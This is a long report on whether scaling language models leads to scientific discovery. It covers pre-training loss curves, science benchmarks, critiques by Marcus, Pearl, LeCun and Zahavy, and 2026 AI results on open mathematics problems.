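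For a while, post-training was the better investment. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 with less pre-training than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the choice to a shortage of chips. Developers did not have enough to both enlarge pre-training and run the experiments that made new models better, or enough in one place for a much bigger run. OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the new post-training, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long while competitors were gaining on it. Post-training needs a lot of trial and error, which is slow on a large model, and high-quality data, which takes time to design.

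On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It reports the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. These values are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and code is more predictable than most prose.

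*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would have taken nearly seven years to fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to AI's help with the work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the line partly reflects a company catching up, and it should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the line's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI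 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of test text is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change after GPT-4 in how it splits text into tokens, which would affect any average per token.

The published chart plots loss against dates, so it cannot show which of these explanations is right. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against computing power, as a scaling law requires. Outsiders need that plot to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods.

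### Why the loss does not tell you which problems a model can solve

Kaplan, whose 2020 advice Chinchilla overturned, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI and pointed out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. Anthropic's capability index is its version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests.

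| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss is a poor guide to how GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 rank on the index. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3, which had far more training in reasoning.

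Even without reinforcement learning, loss would be a poor guide to particular abilities, because it is an average and a smooth loss curve can hide a sudden jump in one of them. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 0.6 percent of such proofs. At 99 percent it completes 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it completes 90 percent. Suppose also that each step is one token and that such tokens make up a hundredth of the test text. Going from 95 to 99 percent then lowers the average loss by about 0.0004, too little to notice on a chart, even though it raises the share of proofs completed from 0.6 to 37 percent.

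OpenAI had a similar experience. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular values of the loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The thresholds therefore describe what has happened so far, and a forecaster cannot use the curve to predict when a model will design a better battery.

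A further difficulty in science is that loss measures how well a model predicts text that people have already written. If the test text includes an outdated textbook, a model gets a lower loss by predicting the textbook's mistakes. A correct result that nobody has written down isn't in the test text. The formula also has no term for discovery, although better prediction evidently does bring better reasoning, since OpenAI's mathematical results would otherwise be hard to explain.

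### A test built around discovery

The alternative is to test models on scientific work directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test called the Scientific Discovery Evaluation. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics began with research projects they cared about, such as finding a new way to make the malaria drug artemisinin. They divided each project into tasks that recur in research, such as predicting the product of a reaction, and collected 1,125 questions about those tasks. In a second part, the models ran whole projects, proposing hypotheses and revising them after feedback from simulations or experiments.

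The main comparison covered ten models:

- GPT-4o, GPT-5-chat, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI
- Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic
- Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI
- DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek

The best scores were 71 percent in biology, 60 percent in chemistry, 75 percent in materials science and 60 percent in physics. GPT-5 had scored 86 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a popular set of difficult science questions not tied to research projects. It scored 85 percent on planning how to synthesize a molecule but only 23 percent on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data. Leading models from different companies tended to fail on the same tasks and often gave the same wrong answers, so taking a vote among them would help little on the hardest questions.

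Adding reasoning helped a great deal, but increasing it further helped much less. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, outscored DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same base model, in all four fields. On one task, judging whether a molecule meets a standard rule of thumb for drugs taken by mouth, accuracy rose from 65 to 100 percent. When Song and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high, its score rose by seven points in chemistry, two in physics and one in materials science, and fell by one in biology.

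Song and colleagues also report diminishing returns from model size, but their evidence for this is weaker. The full GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini, which beat GPT-5 nano, in every field. The apparent slowdown is between generations, where GPT-5 was only marginally better than o3 and clearly worse on eight tasks, and GPT-5-chat hardly improved on GPT-4o. But a newer model does not necessarily have more parameters or more pre-training. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the figures OpenAI published a year later, pre-training had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The evaluation therefore compared generations from a period when OpenAI's base models barely improved, so it is poor evidence about what a much better base model would do.

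Much stronger models have followed. GPT-5 mini ranked 5th of 136 models on Epoch AI's capability index when it came out in August 2025 and later fell to 91st of 242, with a score of 146 against a best of 173 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5 mini*). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, leading models often scored below 10 percent in early 2025, and newer ones exceeded 40 percent by June 2026, according to Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026). These are mostly tests with fixed answers, which Song and colleagues consider a poor substitute for research. But they also warned against concluding that progress had stalled. Some models did well on whole projects even when they scored badly on the component tasks, because they could try something, see the result and adjust.

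### Data, chips, power and money

If model size and training text should grow in proportion, a hundredfold increase in computing power requires about ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on 26.5 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion, about 200 times as many as Chinchilla. Good text is scarce even at much smaller scales. Chinchilla was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, although its formula assumes that most of the text is new. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage where a program can score the answers, because the model then produces its own practice material. It helps less with questions that only an experiment can answer.

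Money is a harder limit than the smooth curve suggests. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If a training run costs $300 million, then at constant prices a run that halves the remaining distance to E would cost $30 billion, and one that halves it again would cost $3 trillion. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, up 130 percent in a year. A very rich company could therefore conceivably pay for the first step, but the second would cost about five times what all companies invested in AI that year.

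Electricity also limits scaling. The AI Index puts the capacity of AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts, about what the state of New York uses at peak demand. Developers cannot raise that a hundredfold in a few years, so further hundredfold gains would have to come largely from more efficient chips and from methods that get more out of each operation.

Methods have improved a lot. The 700-billion-parameter model in the worked example would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, and many far fewer. Even 10²⁶ operations is only about 170 times what Chinchilla used. The formula does not predict that an increase of this size would turn a model that got a third of its exam questions wrong into one that can do a day's programming.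 Much of the difference must come from better data, better algorithms and reinforcement learning.

### Two Stanford reports

Two 2026 reports from Stanford seem to differ on how long scaling can continue. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. According to Constantin's (2026) summary, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel's November report credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. But the panel warns that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. It also doubts that the investment is paying off yet, and expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

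The AI Index, published in April, found that capabilities were "advancing quickly", with no sign of a general plateau. On Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on practical computer tasks, the success rate rose from 20 percent in 2025 to 77.3 percent. Agents solved 93 percent of a set of cybersecurity problems, up from 15 percent in 2024. However, models still had trouble telling the time, and robots succeeded at only 12 percent of real household tasks.

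Both reports can be right because AI100 describes the cost of one ingredient, while the AI Index describes the result of all of them. For example, the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved from 2023 to 2025, yet their scores rose quickly because of reinforcement learning and test-time compute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the leading score on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration could be due to using AI in research and development. nostalgebraist thinks the acceleration may just be the effect of reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

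If nostalgebraist is right, reasoning training lastingly speeds up each company's progress, but only once, and the company would need another new method to speed up again. METR's estimate implies that better models help to produce still better ones, so the pace could keep rising even if data and chips remain scarce. The panel puts its hope in giving models more time to reason, but this has a mixed record in science. GPT-5 gained little from extra effort on most of Song and colleagues' questions.

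OpenAI's loss figures appeared twelve days after the AI100 report. They make the report's warning look weaker, because pre-training was improving faster than at any time since GPT-3.5, but they do not refute it. If most of the improvement came from better algorithms, the panel was right about where progress would come from. If it came mostly from larger training runs, scaling still works and only the panel's objection to its cost remains.

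## Why do critics say current methods cannot reason reliably or make new discoveries?

Many critics accept that scaling will keep lowering the loss but doubt that this will lead models to reason soundly or discover anything important. Some hold that current methods can never do this, others that the methods need far too much data, and others only that today's models fail too often. These claims need different evidence. One success refutes a claim of impossibility, but developers have to show a low error rate to answer a complaint about reliability.

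### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well close to their training examples and badly far from them. In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he describes a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had not seen, but failed systematically on odd ones.

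A network trained to copy even binary numbers tends to fail on odd ones because of how training changes its weights. Every even number in binary ends in 0, and a weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to the last input digit never change. Meanwhile, the unit that produces the last digit of the answer learns to give 0 every time. If the network then receives 1111 (15), it tends to return 1110 (14). Training on more even numbers would not help. A person given the same examples would guess the rule "copy the number", but in Marcus's view a network only approximates the rule's results.

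Marcus extended the argument to modern networks in a 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, and to large language models in a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He later summarized the essay in Fortune (2025), saying that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension, and that they are observed patterns that may stop holding.

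*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple published in June 2025, reports the best-known test of this kind. It used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and can use a third peg along the way but can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the stack grew. Near that point they also began to reason for less time, even though the puzzles were getting harder. Giving the models the solution method hardly helped.

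Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a rebuttal within days. He pointed out that the study had mistakenly included some larger versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, that had no solution, so the models could only fail. He also noted that a model can write only a limited amount of text in one answer. That limit would explain failures on the largest towers, but the 1,023 moves for 10 disks should have fitted. Most importantly, he found that models did well when he asked them for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks.

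A correct program contains the general rule for any number of disks, which is the kind of rule Marcus says networks do not learn. Carrying out the rule move by move is a different skill. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would finish a ten-disk puzzle only 36 percent of the time, and most people would probably do worse. The Apple study is therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable over long calculations without tools, but weak evidence that they could not find the rule.

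Newer models have done well on problems that could not have been in their training data. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that some disagreements with the experts' solutions turned out to be the experts' errors. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Yale researchers reviewed 250 answers that physics tests had counted as wrong and found only 12 real physics errors. On one test, CritPt, a leading model had scored about 32 percent. It solved 94.4 percent of the 54 problems that the researchers kept, but the two scores are not comparable because the researchers had dropped the faulty questions and allowed four attempts at each problem.

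These results, and the 2026 proofs of open conjectures, contradict the strong version of Marcus's claim, that models break down on anything much different from their training data. Marcus could reply that the new problems resemble old ones in ways nobody has noticed, but unless he decides how to measure that resemblance before seeing the results, no success could ever count against his claim. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, proposes a suitable kind of test, in which a model has to find the laws of an invented physics, state them, make predictions and review its own work. A model that did this as well as it does ordinary physics would refute Marcus's claim.

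Marcus's complaint about reliability is better supported. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, cites a comparison of how people and language models rate news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still tended to answer confidently.

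### Can a network learn exact logic?

A stronger objection is that no number of examples can teach a system exact logic. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) tests this on syllogisms, which are simple arguments in formal logic such as "All cats are mammals, all mammals are animals, so all cats are animals." Each of the three statements in a syllogism can take one of four forms (all, some, no, or some are not), and the terms in the premises can be arranged in four ways. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 types, of which 24 are valid.

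Dong and colleagues gave all 256 to GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano, four times each. They used ordinary words such as "Socrates", double words such as "City_Socrates", single letters, and long random strings. They scored the decision and the explanation separately.

| Model | Wording | Right decisions (of 256) | Right decisions with a right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | words | 250 | 160 |
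| GPT-5-nano | double words | 252 | 230 |
| GPT-5-nano | single letters | 250 | 226 |
| GPT-5-nano | random strings | 247 | 222 |
| GPT-5 | words | 255 | 239 |
| GPT-5 | double words | 255 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | single letters | 251 | 236 |
| GPT-5 | random strings | 256 | 231 |

GPT-5 made seven wrong decisions in 1,024. With random strings, where the words could give no clue, it got every decision right but gave a wrong explanation for 25 of them. A logician would not accept a correct conclusion supported by a wrong explanation. The wording also affected the results, which it should not do in logic.

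The study's title makes a claim about all data-driven learning, though, and tests of two models from one company cannot establish that. The larger model did better than the smaller one on every wording, which if anything favors scale. The claim therefore depends on two theoretical arguments about language models, and both are weak. One is that a language model has to divide a total probability of 1 among the possible next words. After "all A are B, all B are C", both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow, but the model cannot give each a probability of 1. This argument confuses how likely a sentence is to come next with whether it is true. If someone asks about each conclusion separately, the model can answer yes both times.

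The other argument is that learning stops once accuracy reaches 100 percent, so a model with perfect scores can never go on to learn real logic. But developers train language models to reduce the loss, which keeps falling after that as a model grows more certain of answers it already gets right.

Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on Euler Net, a small network that takes premises as pictures of circles. It had scored 99.8 percent on its original test, but only 56 percent on random circles. Nineteen rounds of retraining on its own mistakes raised this to 97.8 percent. The retrained network misread half-circles, sometimes completing them and sometimes ignoring them. This demonstrates Marcus's problem well in a narrow network, but it is weak evidence about a language model that could write a short program to check every case of a syllogism. The problem is also not inherent to neural networks,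 since Dong and colleagues say that another network of theirs, built to construct diagrams, handles syllogisms exactly without training data.

They mean to claim impossibility, and they have framed the claim so that no test score could refute it, because they say even 100 percent would not be enough. A more useful standard would be whether a model gets every decision and explanation right in wordings chosen after its training. King's narrower point still stands that a purely neural system cannot guarantee its logic, and this is also part of Marcus's case for hybrids.

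### Correlation and cause

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a proof behind his objection. Pearl distinguishes between seeing that people who took a drug recovered less often and knowing what would happen if somebody gave them the drug. Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that 90 percent of mild cases and 40 percent of severe cases recover with or without it. Doctors give it mostly to the severe cases:

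| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 20 | 80 | 18 + 32 = 50 of 100 |
| Did not take it | 80 | 20 | 72 + 8 = 80 of 100 |

A system trained only on records of who took the drug and who recovered will learn that 50 percent of patients who took it recovered, against 80 percent of those who did not. Those rates are correct predictions for these patients but wrong as advice about whether to give the drug, because 65 percent would recover whether all 200 patients took it or none did. Pearl writes the 50 percent rate among patients who took the drug as P(recovery | drug), and the 65 percent rate if everyone were given it as P(recovery | do(drug)). Records that leave out severity fit a harmful drug just as well as a useless one, so a million more of them would not show which it is.

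This impossibility is real, but it applies to anyone who learns only from such records, including people. People get around it by running experiments or by finding out how the doctors chose their patients. Language models can do some of both. Their training text includes reports of randomized trials, and they can now run experiments themselves. At Yale, a group that includes the physicist Logan Wright lets Claude collect the data and control the laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom. According to The News International, Claude can produce in one night what would take a person a week.

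A model that can run experiments may still fail to learn causes from them. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) cites work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on networks that predict well despite representing the thing they predict inaccurately. One of their networks learned to predict the paths of orbiting planets, but when they adapted it to give the force on a planet, the results did not follow Newton's law. The models in Cang's experiment, described earlier, often measured in the wrong places. For systems that can act, the remaining part of Pearl's objection therefore concerns a weakness of present models. A model that regularly found the causes at work in unfamiliar systems by designing its own experiments would answer it.

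### Is text enough to learn about the world?

Yann LeCun, whose neural networks read checks for American banks, thinks language models learn from the wrong material. He left Meta after 12 years and founded AMI, which raised a reported $1 billion to try a different approach. LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in more data by sight than the largest chatbot has from text (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He usually estimates that a child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, for a total of about 115 trillion bytes. A language model's training set of 30 trillion tokens, at 3 bytes each, contains 90 trillion bytes.

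In Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows* (2026), LeCun calls language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He wants to build world models instead, which are systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, including the effects of their own actions. In early 2025, most academics in the field seemed to share his doubts about scaling alone, according to Fortune (2025).

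LeCun's comparison with a child is weaker than it looks. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes are redundant, whereas text records what people thought worth writing down. People born blind also understand a great deal about the physical world without any of that visual data. LeCun's numbers are a good reason to think that text leaves a lot out, but they don't show whether science requires what is missing.

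Sam Altman replied to LeCun at Stanford in mid-2026. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him calling a bet against scaling language models "quite misguided". As evidence, he cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. According to Blogspan, this proof was new, whereas in late 2025 OpenAI had embarrassed itself by announcing solutions to Erdős problems that its model had only found in the literature.

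The disproof refutes the claim that a language model cannot produce new knowledge. It weakens LeCun's argument less, because mathematics is the science in which seeing and touching matter least. Altman conceded that world models matter for robotics and that language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need good judgment. The AI Index reported that robots still failed at most household tasks. A robot would refute LeCun's argument if it ran on a model trained almost entirely on text and worked about as well as a person in unfamiliar kitchens. Until then, his strongest claim is that text is a slow and expensive way to learn about physical things.

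Altman also expects someone to find a new architecture, or network design, that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a concession that scaling is not enough. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman says only that a better design probably exists. He could believe that and still expect current designs to improve with more scaling. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

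### Inventing a new framework

The Erdős problem was 80 years old when a model solved it. Many scientists think the harder part of their work is finding a question worth asking, or a new way of thinking that changes how they see old questions. Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that science needs "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed". The physicist Suvrat Raju says current models lack scientific taste. When a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics, the models drafted a paper in hours, and people needed weeks to check it.

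In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into three categories: new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or field theory. They list AI examples of new solutions, including protein structures and weather forecasts, and a few of new equations, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter. Their table has a question mark under new frameworks. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is not an example of a new framework, since it concerns equations for fluids from the 19th century.

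Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* uses the example of James Clerk Maxwell to explain why the gap might matter. Maxwell replaced separate laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations, which implied that waves nobody had detected could travel through space. A system trained on the measurements available at the time might have predicted them all perfectly without ever leading anyone to radio. However, Shalyt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. Karl Schwarzschild found a particular solution to Einstein's equations that led physicists to black holes, so a machine that only finds solutions could still change how people think.

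Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes beyond the lack of an AI example so far and calls language models "structurally incapable" of the necessary step. He grants that they can find patterns in data (induction) and derive consequences from premises (deduction), but says they lack abduction, the invention of an explanation for something surprising. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that he thinks they can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but doubts that they can invent a cause nobody has yet put into words.

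Zahavy's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Machines learn by reducing errors, and Newton's theory made hardly any. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A machine that fitted theories to the data would not have needed a new account of space and time, and might well have added Vulcan, as the astronomers did.

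This argument conflates how a model is trained with what it can do afterwards. Prediction errors set a network's weights during training, but a user can ask the trained model to look for something else, such as a contradiction between two accepted theories. Zahavy says Einstein started from such a conflict, between Newton's force acting at a distance and Maxwell's fields, and thinks a modern AI could plausibly notice it. Other revolutions did begin with a glaring error. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), which makes a similar argument, uses the example of Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in discrete amounts. Classical physics had wrongly predicted that a hot object would give off unlimited energy at high frequencies.

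The remaining step is to choose a principle that resolves the conflict. Zahavy thinks Einstein found his by imagining a bodily experience, a person in free fall who feels no weight, and that a machine would need a world model to do the same. This is LeCun's argument applied to discovery. It may be right, but nobody has shown that simulating bodily experience is the only way to reach such a principle. If a language model proposed a new principle, and physicists derived predictions from it and confirmed them, that would refute the claim that language models cannot take this step.

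### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, Hassabis says that a system that passed would be AGI, which he defines as having all human cognitive abilities. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes another version, with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target.

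The test is very strict as a definition of AGI, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was a great exception among humans and that the test therefore defines superintelligence.

The 1911 version may be too easy to test Zahavy's claim. Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, so it would be in the training text. Much of the remaining work was finding mathematics that fitted his principles, and a mistake cost him and his friend Marcel Grossmann two years. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly do that part if given Einstein's 1915 assumptions. Passing the 1911 version would still be astonishing, but passing the 1901 version would be better evidence that a machine can come up with such an idea itself.

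Developers cannot test whether a current model could make a past discovery simply by asking it to pretend that it is 1911, because it has already read about the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the existing theory, in three cases from the history of science and two invented ones. The model was right in 87 percent of trials with the original names, but in only 48 percent when every name was replaced, which is about what guessing would give. Its score on the invented cases also fell, from 83 to 25 percent, so memory of the history books can't explain the whole drop, and the names must have carried some of the meaning. The model still got relativity right every time with the names replaced, because the formula is recognizable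 whatever the symbols are called, which makes relativity a bad subject for testing a model that has read about it.

The test needs a model trained from scratch on old text, and several teams have started work on one. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a model that knows about an event after its cutoff must have seen later text. It also warns that a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account of it. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff and raises Hassabis's question directly. The model's developers estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder. But GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, could not do research in modern physics, so a similar model's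 failure would be weak evidence about scaling.

A pass could also mislead. If a model produced 10,000 theories of gravity and the judges found Einstein's among them, the judges would have done the hardest part by using knowledge from after 1915 to pick it out. For a pass to count, the model would have to choose its best theory and specify an observation that would test it before anyone compared that theory with Einstein's.

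## What have scaled systems solved in mathematics, computing and theoretical physics?

The answer to an unsolved problem cannot be in a model's training data, so open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a model can find anything new. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved many of them, including one from 1859.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. A 10-by-10 square grid with a spacing of 1 has 180 such pairs, a little under two per point. If the spacing is 1/5 instead, a point five steps to the right is one unit away, and so, by Pythagoras, is a point three steps across and four up. Away from the edges, each point then has 12 partners instead of four. By choosing spacings that give each point more partners as the grid grows, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log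 n) pairs, where C is a constant.

The extra exponent C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same must happen in every arrangement. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. With a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, but for large enough n it exceeds n^(C/log log n).

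Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length one. OpenAI was testing this general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one person ran the model and two others verified the proof. Outside mathematicians then checked it and wrote a companion paper. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom, who maintains an online list of Erdős's problems, had already worked out the most sensible version of those that Erdős stated ambiguously.

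Around the start of August, an early version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten more problems. OpenAI said the tokens cost roughly $2,000 (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this to mean $2,000 per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

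### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of its seven Millennium Prize problems. One is whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, even though its internal friction tends to smooth the motion out.

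A simplified example suggests that this need not take infinite energy. Suppose a whirl of fluid repeatedly shrinks to an eighth of its volume while its speed doubles. Its energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so it halves at each step. If the first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps fit into two seconds, and the speed grows without limit in that time.

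OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, describes a vortex that behaves somewhat like this, spiraling inward and stretching thin as it speeds up. A smooth outside force sets the fluid moving from rest. The hard part was keeping that force smooth, because the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction all become enormous and have to cancel almost exactly. Real fluids are made of molecules, so the breakdown has no immediate practical consequences, and engineers can keep using the equations.

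The strategy came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had produced infinite speeds by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions, but the resulting force was not smooth. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story.

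OpenAI's staff also steered the work. On 1 September they heard a rumor that two Millennium problems had fallen, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. An agent is a copy of a model that works on its own and can run code. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution and later passed the best ideas from group to group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages, produced about 130 billion tokens and finished 88 hours after the start. Another model took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several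 million dollars. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that the paper itself acknowledges mathematicians and models working together.

The rumor concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to solve a related problem about frictionless fluids. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from work the two had done with its models. OpenAI denies looking at their data but concedes it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped train the model.

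Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, so the agents may have found two proofs.

### October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so about one in eleven yielded a published result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the average solution took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models, and 127 of the solved problems came with code for a proof checker. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 (Grossman, *Mathslopapocalypse*,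 2026). None of the three withdrawn papers had a proof written for the proof checker Lean, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi (2026).

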